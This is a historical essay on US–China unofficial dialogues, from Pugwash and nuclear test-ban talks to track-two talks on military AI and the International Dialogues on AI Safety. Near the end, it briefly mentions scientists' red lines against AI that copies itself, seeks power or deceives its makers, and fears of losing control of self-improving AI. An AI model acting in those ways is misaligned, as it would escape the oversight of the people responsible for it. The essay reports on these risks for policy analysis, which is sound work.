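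Chinese scientists stopped attending Pugwash conferences after the Moscow meeting in late 1960. China's alliance with the Soviet Union was breaking up, so there was little reason to attend as a show of solidarity. Barrett, in *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, treats 1960 as the start of a radical turn in China's dealings with foreign scientists. Pugwash kept trying for a while to bring them back. In July 1965 its newsletter listed four places for Chinese scientists at the next conference, as many as for Britain, but China did not return until the 1980s.

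China's weapons scientists had their own reasons to distrust arms control. In 1963 Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya, the chief organiser of the atomic bomb project, how to respond to the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Zhu replied with a report titled "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam" (Wang 2019, *Controlled Exchanges*). He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had already done almost all the tests they needed and could continue underground, while China still had to make its first tests in the atmosphere. He concluded that the treaty's main purpose was to stop the Chinese bomb. His suspicion had some basis, since Kennedy did hope that the treaty would put pressure on China's programme.

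Zhou Peiyuan survived the Cultural Revolution, apparently because the premier had put him on a private list of people to protect. In 1985, in his eighties, he reappeared at a Pugwash meeting in Brazil. Members of the Federation of American Scientists met him again in Beijing soon afterwards, and the Federation reported that organised meetings on disarmament had been politically possible in China only since 1984.

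### Panofsky in Beijing

CISAC, the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, reached China's bomb designers through its chairman, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who was advising the Chinese government on a particle collider in Beijing. On 23 May 1988 he met there with about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Panofsky, who had called the guest list "somewhat frightening" in his diary, was accompanied only by an American undergraduate who took notes.

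The first question was where CISAC got its money. Panofsky said it came from private foundations and general funds. China had no such organisation, and one speaker pointed out that scientists who took government money would not be independent, "and you wouldn't want that, would you?" Panofsky replied that CISAC had the same problem with the Soviet Academy, and that informal discussions were still useful if each side briefed its government afterwards.

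Zhu Guangya, who by then helped run the military's science commission, was on the list but did not come. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate who had gone to the United States with Zhu in 1946, arranged for Panofsky and Zhu to have lunch the next day. Zhu promised to do his best, and then obtained permission from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

A CISAC delegation came to Beijing that October, and Zhu again stayed away from the sessions. Hu Side, a weapons designer in the Chinese group, later recalled that the group reported to Zhu every night and that he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. At the closing banquet Panofsky tried to brief Zhu on the talks and was puzzled by his lack of interest in the details.

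At the October meeting, Hu explained why he saw little value in a treaty that banned only the larger nuclear tests. A hydrogen bomb has two stages, and the hard part is perfecting the first, a fission explosion that sets off the second. Hu said that this "primary" usually yielded less than ten kilotons, so designers could go on testing it under a ten-kiloton limit. Even a one-kiloton limit would allow useful experiments. He wanted the superpowers to cut their tests to between one and three a year instead. In May another Chinese participant had preferred an annual quota for every nuclear state over a complete ban, because China still needed to check that its weapons worked.

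The killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 interrupted the exchanges. In 1991 Zhu became chairman of the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, a permanent counterpart to CISAC, and led it to a meeting in Irvine, California. The group's later sponsor, the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, was nominally non-governmental, but every member of the group worked for the government. The two groups kept meeting and published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008.

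### Did the talks bring China into the test ban?

Richard Garwin, CISAC's longest-serving member, listed China's signature of the 1996 test ban treaty among the important achievements of the talks. Wang says only that the dialogue "may also have helped". China had changed its position, and Zhu had heard the American arguments and had access to the leadership. But Chinese archives are largely closed, and Wang cites no record of Zhu advising the government to sign.

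Wang reports that Zhu also gave advice on nuclear testing. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping overruled the weapons programme and ended atmospheric testing, and Zhu and his colleagues concluded that international politics could suddenly restrict their work. They expected the United States to propose a complete test ban, and persuaded the government to speed up its underground tests. After 1992, when a ban looked close, they persuaded it to run a second accelerated series, partly to perfect smaller warheads. China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996, announced a moratorium within hours, and signed the test ban treaty in September.

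Zhu may therefore have valued the talks partly as a warning that a test ban was coming. He could still have been sincere. In Irvine, after a career spent making nuclear weapons, he said that people had exaggerated their military importance. The warning could also have made it easier for China to sign, because weapons designers who have finished their tests have less reason to oppose a ban. But if this reading is right, the dialogue helped China prepare for a treaty that other governments were already negotiating.

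Panofsky made a narrower claim about "peaceful nuclear explosions", the use of bombs for jobs such as digging canals. CISAC had told the Chinese group that American and Soviet attempts had failed. Panofsky thought this probably helped persuade China to give up its objection to banning such explosions and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The timing fits poorly with this claim, because Chinese negotiators were still asking for an exemption from the test ban in the spring of 1996. He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had argued with Panofsky over the subject, did change his mind, but he said it was because of the radioactive pollution, not anything Panofsky had told him.

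The best-documented effect is the training of specialists. In September 1990, probably to prepare for the trip to Irvine, Zhu held a meeting on expanding the staff who studied arms control. He also helped establish arms control physics as a branch of applied physics, with its own students. China thus gained people whose careers depended on understanding treaties, where it had almost none when Panofsky arrived.

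### The weapons laboratories and the Cox Report

CISAC also convened the first meeting between experts from the two countries' nuclear laboratories. The US–China Lab-to-Lab programme grew partly out of such contacts. In its main project, the American laboratories supplied sensors, computers and software, and worked with Chinese institutes to demonstrate how to guard and keep track of nuclear material.

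Roberts dates the laboratory exchanges to 1996–1998 in *Taking Stock* (2020), a collection of American and Chinese papers that he edited. In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs. At about the same time the FBI was investigating Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. Lee later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. The accusations ended the laboratory programme. Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory who had been in Beijing with CISAC in 1988, edited a critical assessment of the Cox Report in 1999, and Panofsky contributed to it.

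Some cooperation on nuclear security resumed later. The two countries opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016 and in 2017 helped remove weapons-grade fuel from a reactor in Ghana. But before going further, the Chinese government wanted an apology for the Cox Report and an acknowledgement that the earlier work had been "legal and mutually beneficial", which Congress refused to give.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz summarises, compared cases where American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing succeeded and failed, and attributed the results to how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. One person can explain a simple idea in a conversation, as Donald Brennan did when he sketched a coded lock for Lev Artsimovich in 1962, but a system for tracking plutonium requires engineers from both countries to work together.

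The 1990s broadly support this explanation. American laboratory staff worked at Russian sites for about two decades, while in China they got little further than a demonstration. But the scientists themselves seem to have trusted each other enough to begin, whereas Congress did not trust the Chinese government. Washington also had a stronger motive to help Russia, where unpaid guards were protecting hundreds of tonnes of uranium and plutonium. That difference in motive has little to do with trust or complexity.

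### Fifteen years of track 1.5

In 2004 the Pentagon began funding a broader track 1.5 dialogue. By Roberts's count it met 22 times up to 2019, with meetings divided between Beijing and Hawaii, at a total cost of about $5 million, or roughly $230,000 per meeting. The main Chinese host was a foundation that military officers had set up, according to *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015).

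The first meeting had 29 participants, and from 2009 the Beijing meetings grew to more than 80. Officers of the Second Artillery, which operated China's nuclear missiles, did not attend at first, then sat silently against the back wall, and eventually presented papers. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general who wrote the main Chinese account in *Taking Stock*, remembered Hu Side giving a substantial briefing on how China was modernising its arsenal.

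The two sides needed four or five years to agree on what basic terms meant. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) recalls that the Chinese looked alarmed when an American spoke of "strengthening deterrence", because to them "deterrence" suggested blackmail. The Americans used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side had reason to strike first or to build more weapons. The Chinese thought it meant the whole balance of power, and wondered if Washington was asking them to stop rising.

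According to Yao, once the two sides understood each other, the Americans stopped questioning whether China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first was genuine, though they still doubted that it would hold in an extreme crisis. The Chinese came to accept that the United States' refusal to make the same promise did not mean it planned to strike first.

The Chinese most wanted the United States to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could destroy much of the other and neither would try to escape this by building defences. Senior American participants agreed that such vulnerability was already an "objective fact", but said no president could admit it to Congress, the public or allies such as Japan, which relied on American nuclear protection. Whether the Chinese had persuaded them or they already held this view, their agreement did not change American policy.

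Even the terms the two sides had agreed on did not always last. Pacific Forum's *In Search of Organizing Principle* (2017) reports that Chinese participants described American use of the phrase "strategic stability" as an important sign that the United States wanted a constructive relationship. They warned that they would question American intentions if the next U.S. review of nuclear policy left the phrase out. The Trump administration soon dropped it.

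Santoro and Gromoll judged the dialogue worthwhile for both countries. China received more information, but most of it was already public, while the Americans heard things they could not read anywhere. Both men had taken part in the talks, and the Pentagon agency that had paid for the talks also sponsored their review. In 2014 IDA, an American defence research institute, assessed how useful the talks were for understanding China's nuclear forces, as part of a study that Congress ordered. Chinese officials could reasonably have seen the dialogue as an intelligence operation, although they were learning from it too.

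### Why official talks did not follow

Washington meant the unofficial dialogue to prepare for official talks. Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed on a high-level nuclear dialogue in 1997, as did Presidents Bush and Hu in 2006. The only result was a seminar at the Pentagon in April 2008. China postponed the next session that year in protest at an American arms sale to Taiwan. In 2010 the Obama administration offered to explain its new nuclear policy in an official briefing, but Beijing declined, probably because it could learn the same things unofficially.

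According to the American account, Chinese participants said that Beijing would hold official talks "when the conditions are ripe" but never explained the conditions. They later argued that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. The Americans had created a forum that gave China much of what it wanted from official talks without the obligations. In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022), Santoro concluded that unofficial meetings should not substitute for official ones.

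The Chinese objections were more substantial than the phrase about ripe conditions suggests. Chinese participants said it made no sense to negotiate about stability when the American arsenal was so much larger than China's. In 1988 China's official position had been that the superpowers must first make deep cuts and stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The participants also expected American officials to press them for figures, and feared that this would make nuclear weapons central to the relationship, as they had been between Washington and Moscow.

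A country with a small arsenal has a practical reason to keep the number and location of its missiles secret, because an attacker without that information cannot be confident of destroying them all. The United States, with thousands of warheads, risked much less by publishing its numbers. American officials replied that Chinese secrecy made them plan for the worst. Both arguments are reasonable, and more talks could not reconcile them unless one government was willing to take a risk.

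Yao also writes that China suspected a hidden agenda in proposals to bring it into disarmament talks with the United States and Russia. According to China-US Focus, the Trump administration demanded in 2019 that China join such talks. In China's view, the United States was asking it to limit a small force while refusing to limit the missile defences that might defeat that force.

The Chinese experts also had less influence than Zhu had had. By the mid-2010s several of them openly favoured official talks, but one admitted that Beijing "was not listening to us". *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* notes that Xi Jinping has centralised power over nuclear policy. By Evangelista's paradox of state strength, this centralisation should have helped any expert who could reach Xi, but none of the regular participants is known to have had access to him.

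### How the series ended and what has met since

China called off the Beijing meeting planned for autumn 2018 after the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese military department and its head. Yao says that Chinese participants had trouble getting visas and that officials harassed several of them at American airports, so some became reluctant to travel. No officers of the missile force went to Hawaii in 2019. The Americans gave their partners until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing meeting and then ended the series. They cited the missed meetings, the falling rank of Chinese participants, the growth and secrecy of China's arsenal, and the failure to bring about official talks.

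Some contacts continued. Academics from the two countries met in Beijing in autumn 2019, and about a dozen experts from each side reviewed the old dialogue by video in September 2020. Yao wrote that year that the CISAC talks were still going on. The two governments met to discuss arms control in November 2023, but China suspended those talks in July 2024, again over arms sales to Taiwan.

In March 2024 the unofficial nuclear talks resumed in Shanghai. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic adviser, had arranged a $200,000 grant for the series after the Pentagon stopped funding it. Chinese delegates assured the Americans that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. The Pentagon had said in October 2023, The Express Tribune reported, that China would consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional defeat in Taiwan endangered Communist Party rule. The delegates could not commit their government,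 and nobody could check what they said. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

During the track 1.5 talks, Chinese participants said their country would never seek parity with the United States, though it might build a larger and more varied force if it had to. In 2020 the Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile at a little over 200 warheads. By early 2025, according to the Sinica Podcast, outside estimates were about three times as high. Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen only after this growth. The timing fits the Chinese explanation that the arsenals had been too unequal for official talks, although Xi had other reasons to want calmer relations with Washington.

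## 2018–2024: US–China talks on military AI

As the Pentagon-funded nuclear dialogue with China was winding down, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began unofficial talks on artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons. They first met in Beijing on 23 October 2019. By the end of 2024 the two teams had met 11 times, by video during the pandemic and otherwise mostly in third countries. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest founded, paid for the talks.

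Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, explained the reasons for it in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). AI had just beaten the best human players at Go, people in both capitals were talking about an arms race, and the two governments hardly communicated on the subject. The teams kept everything confidential for over a year. Then the two chairs, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the retired US Marine general John Allen, described the first three rounds in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). They said the teams had discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how much human oversight the weapons needed, what data developers could train them on, and what international rules the two countries should promote.

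A separate series of unofficial talks began covering AI in about 2018. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined it around 2020.

### Memos and invented accidents

Before the early Brookings–Tsinghua rounds, each team sent the other private memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If officials believe their rival does not understand these failures, they will expect it to deploy unsafe weapons quickly, and may cut corners themselves to keep up. The memos gave each team evidence against that belief. However, they showed only what the other side's experts knew, and a military rushing to deploy weapons might ignore its experts.

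The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-gaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Some involved conventional weapons that attacked by mistake, while others involved disinformation or nuclear weapons. When the teams met in person, she mixed Americans and Chinese on the same side. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices what each considered most dangerous.

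Shanahan's group used a similar method, described in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. In one exercise, a weapon from "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" hit the other country's aircraft and killed the pilot, and the country that owned the weapon blamed the algorithm. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this. A former senior US official in the group said this was an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles. For the excuse to be credible, a country would need records of how it had tested the weapon, and it would have to investigate the accident properly and keep the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed it. The group therefore began drafting guidelines on testing, which the Americans hoped to finish at a meeting in Thailand in May 2024.

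The discussions were sometimes uncomfortable. The former official recalled that, when the group debated acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that a weapon need be only 75 per cent safe. When the Americans objected, the Chinese official asked, perhaps jokingly, whether the cost was "one dead American".

### Two glossaries

Both groups found that they were using the same words for different things. Shanahan's example was that Americans said "system" where the Chinese said something that translates as "platform". In 2023 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams set up a working group on terminology. The Chinese proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and 25 appeared on both lists. That September, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023), the experts intended to publish a joint glossary. The five permanent members of the UN Security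 Council had produced one for nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of work.

In August 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua CISS teams published separate glossaries instead of agreeing on common definitions. This was easier and arguably more useful, because it showed where the two sides differed. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Chinese-language glossary from Tsinghua CISS quotes a 2022 government paper that proposes banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. An American who heard a Chinese diplomat support a ban might therefore assume that it covered many more weapons than the diplomat meant.

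### Who took part

Few of the participants were scientists. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 members of the Chinese team and adds that a few others preferred not to be named. Only one of the 17 ran a technical laboratory, which studied human-computer interaction. Two were retired senior colonels, and most of the others were scholars of international relations, security or law.

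Accounts of the meetings name at least 11 Americans, including at least five former officials or officers. Among the former officials were Allen and Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden and later led the American team. Tucker Hamilton, who had run AI testing for the Air Force, took part in 2025. Michael Sellitto worked on policy at the AI company Anthropic. None of the 11 had a job as a research scientist, though some may have had scientific training.

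The teams also had members from military institutions. Zhu Qichao of China's National University of Defense Technology led the Chinese experts in 2021 and 2022, and a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University helped chair a session in 2024. Its organizers called the series track two, but it was close to track 1.5.

The shortage of scientists mattered less than it would have at Pugwash in the 1960s. Whether a human should decide to launch a nuclear weapon is a question about command and responsibility, on which a retired officer or a lawyer may know more than a computer scientist. Testing standards do require technical expertise, because somebody has to judge what a test can prove about a system that may behave unpredictably in new conditions. Former officials also had better access to governments. Before the Thailand meeting, Shanahan's team spoke to the Pentagon's policy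 and emerging-technology offices, and it planned to brief them afterwards. The former senior official described talking to old colleagues "over a beer". He assumed that somebody at each meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence, and welcomed this because the reports would reach Beijing faster. It is not known what the Chinese participants told their government.

### Restoring military contacts

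In August 2022 China suspended high-level military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, who became the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the administration used unofficial talks to restore them. She said officials "floated some ideas" in those talks about the level at which officers might meet and what they might discuss, then took the ideas back to formal channels to negotiate. At their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume the contacts.

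The ideas came from the US government, which used track two to test them without making an official proposal that Beijing could reject. Beran's account is fairly strong evidence because she was one of the officials responsible and describes what happened to the ideas afterwards. But when she gave it, she was about to lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs such dialogues. A Chinese official's account would help show whether the unofficial talks changed Beijing's position or only helped Washington choose its wording.

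### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi also agreed at Woodside to start official talks on AI. One participant in the Thailand meeting said that AI would probably not have been among the summit's seven results without track two, because officials had to become comfortable with a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. That is plausible, but security officials were already widely discussing AI by the autumn of 2023. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, made further arrangements for the talks in Bangkok in January 2024.

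American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the technical risks of advanced AI and, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*, were not seeking any particular agreement. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* reported that the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Washington was limiting exports of advanced chips to China, partly to slow Chinese development of military AI. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the talks failed because the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

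The two delegations did differ, but less sharply than that. The head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side, but the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) also lists China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the participants. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, who led the American side, were technology-policy officials. Different delegates might have discussed AI testing more productively, but they could not have settled the dispute over chips.

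Ryan Hass, who helped run the Brookings series, later called the official meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda or on what to expect. To help officials prepare, he and Kahl had published Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* in April 2024. It suggested that they discuss human oversight of weapons, attacks on infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfake videos, but it did not suggest export controls. The experts had looked for subjects on which the two countries might agree, which was poor preparation for a meeting at which China wanted to raise export controls, its main grievance.

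Sullivan thought the meeting worthwhile because it was the first of its kind and identified risks that needed more work, but the Biden administration never held a second one.

### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never said this before.

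Shanahan told NPR that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue." Forrest credited the glossaries. Sullivan, whose administration negotiated the agreement, does not credit unofficial talks. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he writes that the negotiations took more than a year, partly because Beijing distrusted American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so a separate agreement with Washington would expose a difference between China and Russia.

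| Date | Unofficial talks | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams meet for the first time. | |
| December 2020 | Fu and Allen report agreement on human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, without mentioning nuclear decisions. | |
| 2022 | | The United States, Britain and France commit themselves to human control over nuclear decisions. |
| By November 2023 | | Negotiations on the Lima sentence have begun, by Sullivan's account. |
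| 5 April 2024 | Hass and Kahl report a "common understanding" that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. | |
| 14 May 2024 | | Officials discuss AI in Geneva. |
| 30 August 2024 | The teams publish their glossaries. | |
| 7 October 2024 | The teams meet in Venice. | |
| 16 November 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm human control. |

The glossaries appeared too late to have started the negotiations. The experts' agreement on nuclear decisions is more likely to have done so. Hass and Kahl published it seven months before the leaders met, so they could not have invented it afterwards. But they did not say when the two teams had reached it, and official negotiations were already under way when they published. A day later, Tsinghua CISS issued its own summary of the dialogue, which listed several points of consensus but not this one. The Chinese team may have been unwilling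 to speak publicly about nuclear weapons before its government did.

The United States had already adopted the principle in 2022, so it did not need persuading. Unofficial talks could have helped by persuading Chinese experts, who then persuaded officials, or by showing the Americans that Beijing might accept such a promise. The second is easier to believe, since it requires only that Kahl or Shanahan pass on what they had heard. Nobody has publicly identified a Chinese official who changed his mind because of the talks, and the Chinese experts may have been repeating a view that their government already held.

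Shanahan and Sullivan could both be partly right, since officials could have spent a year negotiating over an idea that experts had already made familiar. But "only possible" overstates the dialogue's role, because Xi had reasons to agree that did not depend on it. Before the Geneva meeting, Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible power and to gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI.

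The promise also required little military sacrifice. Neither leader probably wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, and neither country can check what the other does in its command posts. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper with replies from both teams, Kahl points out that it is extremely difficult to tell from outside whether even a drone or satellite uses AI. Letting a rival inspect one closely enough to find out could expose military secrets. The small sacrifice makes it easier to understand why the leaders agreed, but harder to understand why they took so long. Sullivan's explanation is that the promise was more difficult politically, because of Chinese suspicion and the risk of annoying Russia.

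The sentence leaves a great deal open. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a member of the Tsinghua team, writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and that both countries should consider AI's benefits. AI could therefore still detect an apparent attack and recommend a response, leaving a human a few minutes to approve it. In his reply to Sisson, Sun warned that such approval is often a formality.

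The American glossary sets a stricter standard for "meaningful human control" of weapons. Operators must be properly trained, make informed, conscious decisions, and have enough information to know that an attack is lawful. The weapon must also have been designed and tested so that they can control it. The leaders' sentence omits "meaningful" and does not define control. Kahl has since proposed that the two countries also promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. A country would have a better chance of detecting a breach of that promise, because the interference would happen in its own networks.

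## 2023–2026: US–China talks on advanced AI

In October 2023 computer scientists from China and the West met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where they discussed how people could keep control of much more powerful AI systems. Former officials and security scholars had dominated the Brookings–Tsinghua talks on military AI, but the founders of IDAIS were leading figures in AI. They were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who had set up an AI institute at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

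The two governments moved more slowly. After their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, they held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. They agreed to start again in May 2026, a month after the fifth IDAIS meeting.

### Five statements

Participants signed a statement at every meeting. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page kept by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Yao among the signatories of the first three statements. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, joined for the second. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports that he and more than 20 others signed the fourth.

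| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments should fund independent safety research in the same proportion. |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. |
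| Venice, September 2024 | States should create an international body for AI safety, and developers should prove that their systems will not cross the Beijing "red lines". |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Governments and developers should agree on red lines and support research on AI that is safe by design. |
| London, April 2026 | States should work together to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. |

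The Venice statement was the most detailed about institutions. Gardels prints its recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would give their national authorities a "safety case", a documented argument that a system is very unlikely to cause harm. Models that came close to a red line would face stricter checks than weaker models. Gardels compares the series with Pugwash and calls the Venice agreement historic, but he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting.

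The London statement was more urgent. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states had possessed. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds at which a model would need testing and perhaps a delayed release, and to write these into a "legal compact". They considered delay most important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled after release. To prevent biological attacks, they recommended mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data.

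Laws, company policies and official texts are hard to trace to the wording of these statements, even where the ideas match. No major developer has publicly adopted the one-third target, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* announced in 2023. The Venice signatories wrote that their framework built on companies' existing voluntary commitments, so some of its ideas came from the companies.

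There are a few possible signs that the scientists' statements had influence in China. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mentions that CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, renamed part of a safety benchmark "bottom lines/red lines". But "red line" is a stock phrase in Chinese politics. China also published an action plan on AI governance, with detailed safety proposals, at the conference that followed the Shanghai meeting. Scientists had signed the Shanghai statement only days earlier, too late for the plan's drafters to borrow from it, though they might have read the previous three.

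The scientists reached senior officials. The Shanghai meeting ran from 22 to 25 July, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. On 24 July the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, a member of the Politburo, met Hinton and other experts, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). But China's leaders also had their own advisers. *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, names one of them, Zheng Nanning. He had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, and he warned the conference that people could lose control of AI that improved itself.

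### What rivals can discuss safely

IDAIS is one of several such forums. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in September 2026 that Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogue series between China and the West. Some, like the Brookings series, focus on security, and others cover AI as part of a wider agenda such as economics.

These talks all risk teaching a rival something useful. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) considers two ways this could happen. A participant might explain how to build more capable AI, or might reveal how capable a country's AI already is. Discussing safety research can give away the first kind of information by accident. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes it easier to control but also more useful, including for hacking.

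Participants might reveal capabilities on purpose to build trust, or simply by discussing where their companies are investing. A rival could then prepare countermeasures or attack infrastructure it had learned was poorly protected. It is less clear whether such knowledge would also speed up an arms race. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models with different results. More information about rivals makes a race more dangerous in the older model, but in the newer one this happens only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning.

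Guest and Williams conclude that many subjects carry little of either risk. Experts can compare national regulations, discuss how to organise outside audits, propose red lines, and describe how an accident might happen. They can also share some technical methods that do little to make models more capable, such as ways to detect abnormal behaviour in a system. Much of this is already public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, lists the assessment of loss-of-control risks among its priorities. Guest and Williams leave out espionage against attendees, which depends little on the agenda.

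*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) extends the question from dialogue to joint research. It assesses how far each of four research areas carries four risks: making AI more capable everywhere, helping the rival more than oneself, exposing other secrets, and giving the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

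Bucknall and colleagues found verification and shared protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification confirms something a country has already declared, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, so the country need not reveal much more. But an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security, and a rival that helped design the checks could build in a way to cheat. The researchers suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are harder because testing whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon requires sensitive knowledge of such weapons.

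These opinions are reasoned but not based on measurements. All 22 authors listed Western institutions, and they include Bengio and staff of the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. A Chinese team might rank the risks differently, especially the risk of letting foreigners into a data centre.

### Looking for common ground

Siddiqui and colleagues compared what the two countries tell their own people about AI. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They left out international declarations because governments may be merely polite in them. They marked 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese, and sorted them by the risk or the type of regulation discussed. Two researchers independently judged whether the countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

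Overlap between the US and China was strong on the risks of unreliable systems and of giving users too little information about how systems work. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and bias, and weak on privacy. On regulation, both countries wanted to consult many groups and to use AI itself to improve safety, but they had less in common on liability and on what companies should disclose.

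The two sides could use the same word and mean different things. American documents addressed whether AI would help people build chemical weapons they could not build otherwise. CAICT tested for hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of a Chinese standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not.

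The sample was also uneven. Chinese companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese passages, while 161 of the 189 American passages (85 per cent) came from the executive branch, mainly from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, five months before the paper appeared, so the comparison describes an American policy that had already ended.

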